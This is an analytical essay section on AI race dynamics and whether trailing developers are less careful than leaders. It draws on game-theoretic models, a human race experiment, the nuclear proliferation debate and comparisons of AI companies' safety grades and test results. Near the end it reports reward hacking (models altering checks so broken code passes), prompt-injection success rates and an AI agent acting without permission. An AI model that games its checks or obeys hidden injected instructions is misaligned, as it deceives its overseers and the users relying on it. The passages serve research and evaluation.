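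Pacing can fail in two ways. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and hold its lead despite the risk. For a middle range of risks, the same firms can settle into either pacing or a permanent race, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of the paper's examples, a leader considers slowing down until the follower catches up. If it expects the follower to race forever, its expected profit is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more, from racing at once, so it races. If it expects the follower to slow down after catching up, it does better to slow down itself.

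In this middle range, a leader's belief that its followers will be careless can start out false and still lead to a race in which nobody is careful. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a less stark response from rivals: when one company slows down, the others slow down too, but by less.

The assumption that a firm behind the frontier adds no risk is convenient for the leader because it excludes the possibility that a second developer misuses or loses control of AI that the leader already handles safely. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to that possibility in an extension of their model, where the winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest.

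Both states become less careful as a result. In the simplest version, where no state knows any capabilities, each state's safety is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), as long as it was not already at its maximum. With equal shares and an enmity of 0.9, the factor is 0.55, so each state is little more than half as careful as before. Its precautions now count for only half as much when it wins, and when it loses they help to protect a rival's success that it hardly values. The losing state is therefore a real danger in this version, but it isn't especially careless, because the leader responds to that danger by taking less care too.

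### People playing a two-company race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The experiment paired participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform. Each participant played a company developing a technology, and in every round chose either Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe.

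A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company with the most steps at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split it. Acting Unsafe was penalised only at this point, when a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had acted Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner that had acted Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

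Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main expectations. People would act Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they acted Unsafe. But participants acted Unsafe in 56 percent of decisions in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. After seeing participants behave differently from what their original model implied, the researchers added the 10 percent group. Participants in that group acted Unsafe in 64 percent of decisions, so people did respond somewhat when the risk was very low.

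The findings about leading and trailing come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after seeing the experiment's results. The regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, excluding each player's opening move. In one version, a lead of one step lowered the odds of acting Unsafe by about 26 percent (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). In another, which did not control for the player's opening move, the coefficient was −0.238 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

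Even those estimates apply only when both players had acted Safe in the previous round. For a player who had just acted Unsafe, the estimated effect of a lead changes sign. In the version with the stronger result, it is about +0.17 if the rival had acted Safe and +0.21 if both had acted Unsafe. In simpler regressions that assume position has the same effect in all situations, being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play (+0.106 or +0.065), though neither estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard. One likely reason is that players in front were often there because they were inclined to act Unsafe, and they continued to do so. The paper's title is therefore stronger than the regressions support.

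The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player did. In the regression that gave −0.296 for a lead, a player's odds of acting Unsafe were more than 80 percent higher after a rival's Unsafe move (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), for players who were about level and had last acted Safe. This association was weaker (0.282, p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play, so part of the apparent imitation may come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations shows what caused a player's next move, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

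If people do copy their rivals, a follower's caution depends on the leader's behavior as well as the size of its lead. A leader that rushes would then produce the careless followers it fears. Critch makes a similar argument about companies that plan pivotal acts. Visible restraint by the leader might make followers more careful.

The rules of the experiment also gave trailing players a reason to be careless. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Are More Diverse* that a company that finishes behind in the game never faces the setback. A player with no hope of catching up could therefore act Unsafe in every remaining round and keep the extra points at no risk. In reality, a company that is second to build dangerous AI can still suffer the catastrophe it causes.

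A more serious limitation is that players who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings. The experiment can show how people gamble with their own money under competition, but the premise is about developers that gamble with everyone's lives. People might be more careful when others would suffer, or less careful when others would bear most of the loss. The participants were also ordinary internet users playing for a few pounds, 44 percent of them from South Africa, rather than executives with advisers, regulators and a reputation to protect.

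Other research gives some support to the idea that trailing encourages risk. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier contest experiments in which participants often took greater risks when their probability of winning was low. The literature they review, including Genakos and Pagliero (2012) on interim rank in tournaments, links risk-taking under competition to relative standing, gender, earlier wins and losses, and the rules of the contest, so an effect in one setting may not carry over to another. When Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same race in place of people, the models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind.

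### Whether races select careless leaders

In the experiment, winners acted Unsafe more often than losers. The rules guarantee this result, so it isn't evidence that races reward recklessness. Both players in a pair play the same number of rounds, and the only way to get ahead is to act Unsafe more often than the rival, so the result would have been the same if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin.

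It is still a good illustration of how selection could work. If competitors are equally able and safety work slows them down, the leader must have been the least careful, which is the danger that Rendall and colleagues see in a race to AGI. The first follower to catch up would then be more careful than the leader, and each later arrival more careful still, which is the reverse of the premise that developers who catch up will be less careful.

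Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite order because their teams differ in capability. When each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team wins even though it is also the most careful. Which order is more realistic depends partly on whether developers differ more in capability or in caution.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two developers have fixed levels of capability and safety, each normally distributed and independent of the other, and that the one with the higher c − s leads. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of capability and σ_s that of safety. The probability that the leader is the less careful of the two is

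1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = σ_s / √(σ_s² + σ_c²).

If the developers are equally capable, the leader is always the less careful one. If capability and safety vary equally, the probability that the leader is less careful is 75 percent. If capability varies three times as much as safety, that probability is about 60 percent, so who leads is only weak evidence of who is more careful.

The calculation assumes that a company's caution is fixed. To the extent that caution depends on position in the race, a company that got ahead by skipping tests may start running them once its lead gives it time. The two effects work in opposite directions, and either could be larger.

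Selection for less caution should be strongest among developers with similar chips, money and staff, because skipping a few weeks of testing can change their order. The companies that have traded first place since 2024 are in this position. Resources probably decide who leads between one of those companies and a much smaller open-weight developer, so the smaller developer's being behind is almost no evidence of how careful it is.

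## The dispute over whether later nuclear states would be less careful

Race models treat each developer as a single decision-maker that chooses a level of safety and then achieves it. The debate over the spread of nuclear weapons is the longest-running real argument about careless followers, and its main disagreement was whether states work like that. Within 35 years of the first bomb, seven countries had nuclear weapons, counting India and Israel. Many people in the older nuclear states expected the next ones to be less responsible.

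### Why newcomers might be careful

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that there was little reason to expect later nuclear states to be less careful. He reasoned that states take little care when they expect a war to do them little harm, as Britain and France did before the Crimean War, and much more when they could lose everything. In his view, a government doesn't have to be wise to see what a few warheads would do to its cities, and even a modest chance of retaliation outweighs most of what it could gain. His examples were two rulers whom Westerners often called irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come, and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya kept his 1977 clashes with Egypt from escalating.

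Waltz thought this pressure would be strongest on weak states. A nuclear-armed Libya, for example, would have to fear that another country would blame it for an anonymous attack and strike back. He expected new nuclear states to guard their weapons well for the same reason, since a warhead that hit a neighbour by mistake could also bring retaliation. He thought they could manage this because they would need only a few warheads, which are easy to hide, and would already have the trained technicians needed to build and maintain them. The least stable governments would rarely acquire weapons, he argued, because a weapons programme takes years to produce results.

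He added that people had once feared a nuclear China in the same way, and that their fears had proved unfounded. But he was defending a slow spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote that a rapid spread might be destabilising, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons.

### Why good intentions might not be enough

Waltz gives reasons to expect that new nuclear states will want to be careful. In *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter revised from his 1994 article, Scott Sagan accepts that these states have an interest in keeping their weapons safe, but he denies that this is enough, because he doubts their ability to do so. Similarly, according to a summary in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Arms Control* pages, pessimists about India and Pakistan argue only that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons, not that the countries' statesmen are irrational.

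Large organisations follow routines, and their units pursue budgets, independence and promotion as well as safety. After an accident, Sagan writes, senior people tend to blame the operator, because firing someone is cheaper than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they have good reason not to report near misses. Sagan builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems with many hidden interactions and little slack. Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* adds the effect of internal politics.

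All this applies to the oldest nuclear states too, but Sagan gives further reasons why newcomers would have more accidents. Some can't afford good safety devices. United Nations inspectors found an Iraqi bomb design so unstable that one of them said a rifle bullet could set it off. Secret programmes escape outside scrutiny and can't run full tests. Neighbouring rivals have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union at first had hours.

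A leader who fears a surprise attack may also let junior commanders decide when to fire. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorised officers to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. That January, American bombs blew up an Iraqi ammunition bunker with such force that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington whether the explosion was nuclear.

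The fifth reason is political unrest. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. According to Sagan, Nie knew the risk but wanted a visible success to protect the weapons programme from political radicals. China attacked nobody, as Waltz says, but it took a reckless chance with its own population. Nie knowingly traded safety for an advantage inside his own government, so the danger did not come only from a lack of ability.

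The five reasons are grounds for worrying about particular newcomers, not about every country that acquires the bomb late. A rich and stable country with distant enemies could acquire it late and face few of these problems.

### Near-accidents in the American arsenal

Sagan treats the United States as a hard test of his theory, because it has a professional military under firm civilian control. If its organisations failed, he reasons, others would probably do worse. Three of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

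- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles and then launched the tenth on a test that it had scheduled before the crisis. Nobody responsible considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for an attack.
- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. Someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities.
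- On 28 October, the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had put a tape of a simulated attack into the system, and officers discovered this only after the expected explosion failed to happen.

A fourth case involves a safety measure. The Strategic Air Command kept a bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling above the base at Thule in Greenland, so that it would know if the Soviet Union destroyed the early-warning radar there. If the bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had exploded, the explosion would have looked like the attack that the bomber was there to detect.

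Sagan finds that the military commands learned little from these episodes and repeated the same kind of risky operations during a nuclear alert in 1973. Safeguards also arrived slowly. The incident at Malmstrom shows the need for Permissive Action Links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, but Gusterson (2005) lists them among the safety improvements of the 1970s and 1980s, a generation after the first bombs. A newcomer that had such locks from the start would be ahead of where the leader was at the same stage.

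These cases are strong evidence that the leader was less safe than it believed, but weaker evidence that followers would be worse, because much of the danger came from the size and readiness of the American arsenal. A country with a few disassembled warheads has no armed bombers in the air and no missiles for its officers to rig. Sagan concedes this when he advises the United States and Russia to become more like some of the new nuclear states, which had small arsenals, stored the weapons in parts away from the missiles and aircraft, and kept the warheads in civilian custody. He expected this advantage to disappear once the new states deployed complete weapons.

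### The charge of a double standard

Waltz complained that Westerners who feared nuclear weapons in the Third World were repeating an old imperial prejudice and substituting speculation for evidence. Starting in 1999, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did his fieldwork among American weapons scientists, developed this complaint into a full critique. He examined four common arguments against proliferation, including that poor countries shouldn't spend money on nuclear weapons, and contended that all four assume "we" can be trusted with the bomb and "they" cannot.

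In a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he calls this way of thinking nuclear orientalism. One of his examples is a pamphlet he received at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which warned that smaller nations might lack the restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union had shown. Another is the claim that public opinion restrains democracies from acquiring the bomb. He replies that Britain, France and the United States all decided to build theirs without public debate. He also recalls President Nixon telling a group of congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and have millions of people dead in 25 minutes.

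If Gusterson is right, many people would have thought new nuclear states were reckless however those states behaved, so the popularity of the belief is not evidence that it is true. This doesn't show that the new nuclear states were careful. His objection is also stronger against claims about national character than against Sagan's argument, which begins with American failures. It still applies to Sagan's inference that other countries must do worse than the United States, because Sagan ranks their institutions before examining them.

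### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Karl (2001), in *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia*, compared what they did next with what each camp had predicted. Pessimists expected them to move quickly to assembled weapons, ready to fire on warning. Optimists expected that a lack of money would keep the arsenals small, simple and therefore easier to control. Three years after the tests, neither country had deployed nuclear weapons in the field. The US Defense Department believed that India would need a few days to a week to assemble a few weapons, and that Pakistan probably stored its weapons in parts too. In India, at least three agencies had to cooperate to assemble a warhead and enter the launch codes. Karl provisionally concluded that the record supported the optimists far better.

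Karl's evidence includes some alarming exceptions. When V. P. Singh became India's prime minister in 1989, he found no formal procedure for deciding what to do if an attack destroyed Delhi. Just before its own tests in 1998, Pakistan feared an Indian strike on its nuclear sites, put its forces on high alert and deployed missiles aimed at India. American officials quickly dismissed the fear, and Karl concedes that Pakistan may have invented it to deflect international pressure. He also says that India's Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapon cores, had a notoriously poor safety culture.

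Civilian control, which Sagan regards as the main protection, had a drawback in India. Civilians kept the armed forces so far from nuclear planning that military units had never rehearsed the operations they might have to carry out. Karl notes that this lowers the risk from aggressive officers but raises the risk of an accident if India ever has to deploy its weapons in a hurry. In Pakistan, where the army ran the programme, the worry was instead about aggressive officers.

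A later accident fits Sagan's account better. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. The Indian government blamed a malfunction during routine maintenance, and later dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Nobody in the government had wanted to take that risk. But the missile was not part of a nuclear operation, so the accident is weak evidence of how well India controls its warheads.

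Neither India nor Pakistan has had an accidental nuclear explosion or a nuclear war since 1998, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each country has the same independent chance r of such a disaster every year, the chance that both avoid one for 28 years is (1 − r)^56, which is still 5 percent when r is 5.2 percent. The record therefore can't confidently rule out a yearly risk as high as about 5 percent in each country. The older nuclear states have avoided the same disasters, so counting disasters can't show which group is safer, and both sides of the debate rely instead on near misses and on how states store and control their weapons.

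### Leaders who considered striking first

The leading nuclear states faced a version of the urgency argument. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the US Joint Chiefs of Staff about the day when the Soviet Union would be able to destroy the United States. He wrote that waiting for that day would entrust American survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". In November 1954 the Joint Chiefs told the National Security Council that they could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if the war came before the Soviet Union had plenty of weapons.

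President Truman had already rejected preventive war, largely on moral and domestic political grounds. Sagan reports that Eisenhower rejected it mainly because of what would follow a victory. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. In the early 1960s, American officials sounded out Moscow about a strike on China's nuclear sites, but Moscow refused to cooperate. In 1969, the Soviet military prepared for a possible strike on China itself.

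A leader that had acted on these fears would have started a war to prevent one that never happened. But luck may partly explain why it didn't happen, and Sagan compares the superpowers' record to a walk across thin ice. He also notes that the strongest advocates of striking first were military officers, whose training favours decisive attacks and who would not have to manage the world afterwards. Waltz adds that such strikes can backfire. He thinks Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor only made Arab states more determined to build a bomb and more secretive about it.

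### What carries over to AI

Waltz's argument that a new nuclear state holds back because another state might destroy it applies poorly to AI developers. A developer of misaligned AI is in danger even without an enemy, because its own system could kill its staff along with everyone else. That should be an even stronger reason for caution, but only for a developer that believes in the danger. Nobody doubts that a warhead can destroy a city, but a developer may sincerely think that its AI is safe or that misalignment is a fantasy.

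A nuclear state also gives up less by showing restraint than an AI company does. It gets most of what it wants from a warhead without firing it, and India and Pakistan could keep theirs disassembled. A company earns almost nothing from a model it never runs. Waltz also relied on nuclear weapons spreading slowly, and AI doesn't share that slow pace. A new nuclear state appeared about every six years between 1945 and 1980, while the closest AI rivals are now weeks apart.

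Sagan's argument applies better to AI because it doesn't depend on retaliation or on leaders holding any particular belief. An AI company can also have units with conflicting goals, employees who keep quiet about near misses, and systems that nobody fully understands. But this is equally true of the leader. Whether a given follower is worse than the leader depends on factors that vary by developer, such as how much money it has for testing and whether any outsider can overrule it.

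The nuclear debate and the urgency argument also differ in how much harm a single failure would do. Waltz wrote that if weak states used nuclear weapons, "the world will not end". The accidents Sagan fears would mainly harm people nearby, unless one led to mistaken retaliation. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the nuclear debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. The imbalance is greater in the urgency argument, where a single failure is a global catastrophe.

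Teaching followers that lack skill is an alternative to stopping them by force, but it has its own risk. Sagan favours sharing secure storage methods, safer weapon designs and ways of screening staff, but he warns that this help would do harm if it convinced a new nuclear state that it could safely keep a large arsenal on high alert. An AI leader that shares its safety methods runs a similar risk, since a cautious follower could rely on a method that works only moderately well and run a system it would otherwise have left alone.

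## Rival companies' safety practices compared

Researchers can examine AI companies' safety practices before ranking them, which Sagan did not do with the institutions of new nuclear states. Most of the large companies publish some safety documents, and outsiders can test their models. Two nonprofits have graded the companies side by side, and a few testers have run the same tests on models from rival companies.

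### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It published the fourth and newest edition, Summer 2026, in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains:

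- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company ran on its flagship model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and whether outsiders took part.
- Current Harms (9) covers scores on standard safety tests, real-world incidents, privacy and military work.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.
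- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers what the company discloses and how it responds to proposed safety laws.

Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, and Robert Trager, a co-author of two of the race models described earlier. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit but had to grade against an absolute standard, whatever the company's size or country. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, counting an F as 0, a D as 1 and so on up to 4 for an A.

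The table shows the results alongside those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | yes |
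| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | no |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | no |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | no |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | – | no |

Anthropic's score of 2.66 is only a C+. The three companies with failing grades are xAI of the United States, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France.

### Safety scores beside capability

The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the companies racing hardest toward the frontier of capability. They also have the four highest safety scores among the nine companies in its index. If capability and safety scores were unrelated, the chance of these four taking the top four places would be 1 in 126. DeepSeek, which came second to last on safety, had no model in the top ten of the capability leaderboard that the institute consulted in April 2026. The index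 therefore fits the premise that followers are less careful, at least when the four leading companies are compared as a group with the other five.

Within the leading group, the order depends on the capability test. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra below both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Days later the firm revised its index, and Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place. Meta's safety score is about one point below OpenAI's. That is a large difference for two companies whose models can change places when a tester updates its questions.

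Nine companies are too few to show why the leaders score higher. The top four are large American companies (Google owns the London-based DeepMind) with the money for big safety teams and a habit of publishing in English. Any of these traits could raise their scores even if being ahead doesn't itself make a company more careful. The nine also aren't a sample of all followers, and the least careful follower may well be a company that nobody has graded. The institute chose the nine mainly because they had strong models, but it left out Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 was ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the cyber tests by CAISI and AISI.

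The two editions of the index also allow a rough comparison at the same capability rather than on the same date. They appeared seven months apart, which is also the average lag that Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models, so Z.ai's score from July 2026 (0.88) can be compared with Anthropic's from December 2025 (2.67). The gap is nearly the same as when comparing scores from the same date, because Anthropic's score had hardly changed. Having weaker models at the time therefore isn't the only reason for Z.ai's low score.

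### What the grades measure

The index's main weakness is that it relies on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It has to take official reports as truthful, and it can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey. The only companies that did not answer were the four at the bottom of the table: xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Careless companies may be less willing to answer. But not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because answering is one of the indicators and because the experts have less evidence to give credit for.

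If we drop the Information Sharing domain and average the other five, Anthropic scores about 2.5, OpenAI 2.2, Google DeepMind 1.9, Meta 1.3 and Mistral 0.3, and the order of the nine companies doesn't change. This only partly answers the objection, because the experts' evidence in the other domains also came mostly from published documents.

The Current Harms domain depends least on paperwork, and its results differ from those of the other domains. Anthropic leads with a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a C, and Z.ai and Alibaba have a C-. Meta and DeepSeek have a D-, and xAI and Mistral fail. On outcomes, two of the Chinese followers are therefore close to two of the leaders, and Meta is well behind both groups. The domain is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, though, because it covers watermarks, privacy and children's safety as well as resistance to misuse.

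The Existential Safety grades bear more directly on the urgency argument. Anthropic and OpenAI have a D+, Google DeepMind has a D and the other six have an F. The experts found that even the top three had no explicit strategy for controlling very powerful AI, and scored higher only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. The followers do worse than the leaders here, but by a much smaller margin than on disclosure, where the grades run from B+ to D-.

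None of the domains directly measures how much speed a company would give up for safety. No one can convert the scores into probabilities of catastrophe either, so a gap of nearly two grade points may or may not be large enough to support the urgency argument.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only the companies' safety frameworks. In its July 2025 ratings, it checked each one against 65 criteria. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it and 100 percent if the company has exemplary measures in place, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Anthropic's score as 35 percent, the highest, and Meta's as 22 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. SaferAI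 rated none of them better than "weak".

The order is almost the same as in the index a year later, except that Meta was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because the Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's criteria for its Safety Frameworks domain and used evidence SaferAI supplied, although its own experts set the grades.

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover four tasks: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. The researchers asked what the frameworks commit each company to do, which matters because new laws increasingly rely on these documents.

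A detailed framework can also contain weak commitments. Between the two editions of the index, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, and one of the institute's experts thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks still rose from C+ to B-, and the experts praised its definitions, risk thresholds and provisions for outside review. These are merits, but a leader with an excellent framework and a weak promise to pause may be no more willing to wait than a follower that has no such framework or promise.

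### How rival models behave in the same tests

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index doesn't certify how safely any particular model performs. Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what developers disclose about their safety work.

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found o3, OpenAI's model for step-by-step reasoning, better aligned than Anthropic's own models. But two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, showed little resistance to requests for help with planning terrorist attacks or designing bioweapons. OpenAI found Anthropic's models easier to trick with certain kinds of prompt. Anthropic's models also refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in tests for false statements, which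 reduced errors but made the models less useful.

Both companies warned that such artificial tests may not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic conceded that its set-up may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models. Even so, the results show how much one company's models can differ. OpenAI had both the best-aligned model in Anthropic's tests and the models most open to misuse, so a single grade for the company would have hidden most of what the testers found.

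The newest comparison covers more developers. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 public benchmarks, on 1 December 2026. The benchmark most closely related to misalignment measures reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a flaw in its scoring to get a good result without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the checks so that the broken program passes.

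iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1 percent. Models from these two companies took the first seven places. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated at a rate of 50.9 percent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Gray Swan itself gives a slightly different range for the leading models of the two companies, from 0.7 to 9.5 percent.

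The two companies that lead the index also have the models that cheat least, which is better evidence for the premise than any grade for documents. The exception is Google DeepMind, which ranks third in the index but whose model cheated more often than Grok. That model is from Flash, Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so comparing it with other companies' flagships may be unfair. But people use cheaper models too, so a careful company would also take care with those.

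Google's models did best on another benchmark, which tests resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI reads while it works. With up to 15 attacks allowed, Gray Swan's testers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3 percent of cases and Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.5 percent, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Resistance to attackers and honesty about a task are evidently separate, and a developer can work on one and neglect the other.

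Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but there is no sign that it treated Nvidia leniently, since Nvidia's model had the worst published result on prompt injection. The small number of scenarios is a larger problem, because there are only 25 and a different set might produce a different ranking. Cheating on a test task is also very different from trying to escape human control, even if both begin with an AI pursuing something other than what its developer wanted.

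These tests also compare models on the same date, not at the same capability. Nobody has published reward-hacking rates for the older OpenAI and Anthropic models that were as capable as Grok 4.7 is now. The 2025 cross-tests showed that a leader's models also behaved badly then. Part of the gap between leaders and followers could therefore be a delay, with followers reaching the leaders' current standard some months later.

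### What latecomers inherit

Companies that catch up might be safer than the leaders were at the same stage, because they can copy methods the leaders had to invent, learn from the leaders' accidents, and work under laws that didn't exist earlier.

Developers have clearly copied one another in publishing safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed the idea behind these documents in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one, including latecomers such as xAI and the Korean company Naver. Among the nine companies in the index, however, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had none in June 2026, although examples they could copy had been public for almost three years.

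Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get help with weapons from Claude Opus 4.7, among other tests for dangerous capabilities. Meta's tests of Muse Spark were comparable in several respects. Meta tested a version trained to be helpful without refusing, a technique that the leaders also use, and ran the most sensitive tests on isolated computers. It concluded that the model posed a high risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

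By contrast, the institute's grading sheets record no published biological-risk tests for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Z.ai did publish GLM-5's score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in real software. Anthropic runs the same test to judge how dangerous its models are, but Z.ai presented the score as a measure of ability and apparently had no interest in treating it as a warning.

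Even a company that publishes a framework may release a model that attackers can easily manipulate. Nvidia is on METR's list of twelve, and its Nemotron model followed hidden instructions in 94.3 percent of cases. Frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so Nvidia may have kept to its own policy. But the result gives little support to the hope that companies that adopt frameworks will also adopt good safety habits.

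Evidence that followers learn from other companies' accidents is harder to find. One of the institute's experts thought Alibaba responded properly when one of its AI agents acted without permission, but that was Alibaba's own accident. Several leading companies disclosed serious incidents in 2026. Followers can use those disclosures to check their own systems for the same faults, but the index does not record whether any did.

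Large developers that catch up face safety rules that did not bind OpenAI when it released GPT-4 in 2023. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. SB 315 also requires independent audits. In Europe, companies that sign a code of practice for meeting the AI Act's requirements commit to model evaluations that are at least state of the art.

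These laws would do most to improve a follower that neglects tests or hides the results. They would do less about one that tests thoroughly and releases its model whatever the results, since the American provisions are mainly about disclosure and refer back to a framework that the company writes itself. They also bind large developers, so they may not cover a small follower. Mistral, the European company in the index, came last despite the EU's strict rules. However, the experts graded it before the main compliance deadlines, so its rank is weak evidence of how well the law will work.

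Followers also have less to inherit when they catch up quickly, which is the situation the urgency argument describes. A follower ten years behind can inherit a whole body of methods and law, while one six months behind gets only six months' worth. New York enacted the RAISE Act only in December 2025, and a law that arrives between two generations of models soon applies to leaders and followers alike.

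Changes in the index scores offer a modest test of whether care is spreading. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the average score of the top three companies hardly changed, from 2.35 to 2.32, while the average of the five followers graded both times fell from 1.08 to 0.84. The gap grew from about 1.3 points to 1.5, but it should have narrowed if care were spreading. However, the institute had added indicators on incidents and military work, and one new expert had joined the panel, so some of the fall may come from changes in the grading.

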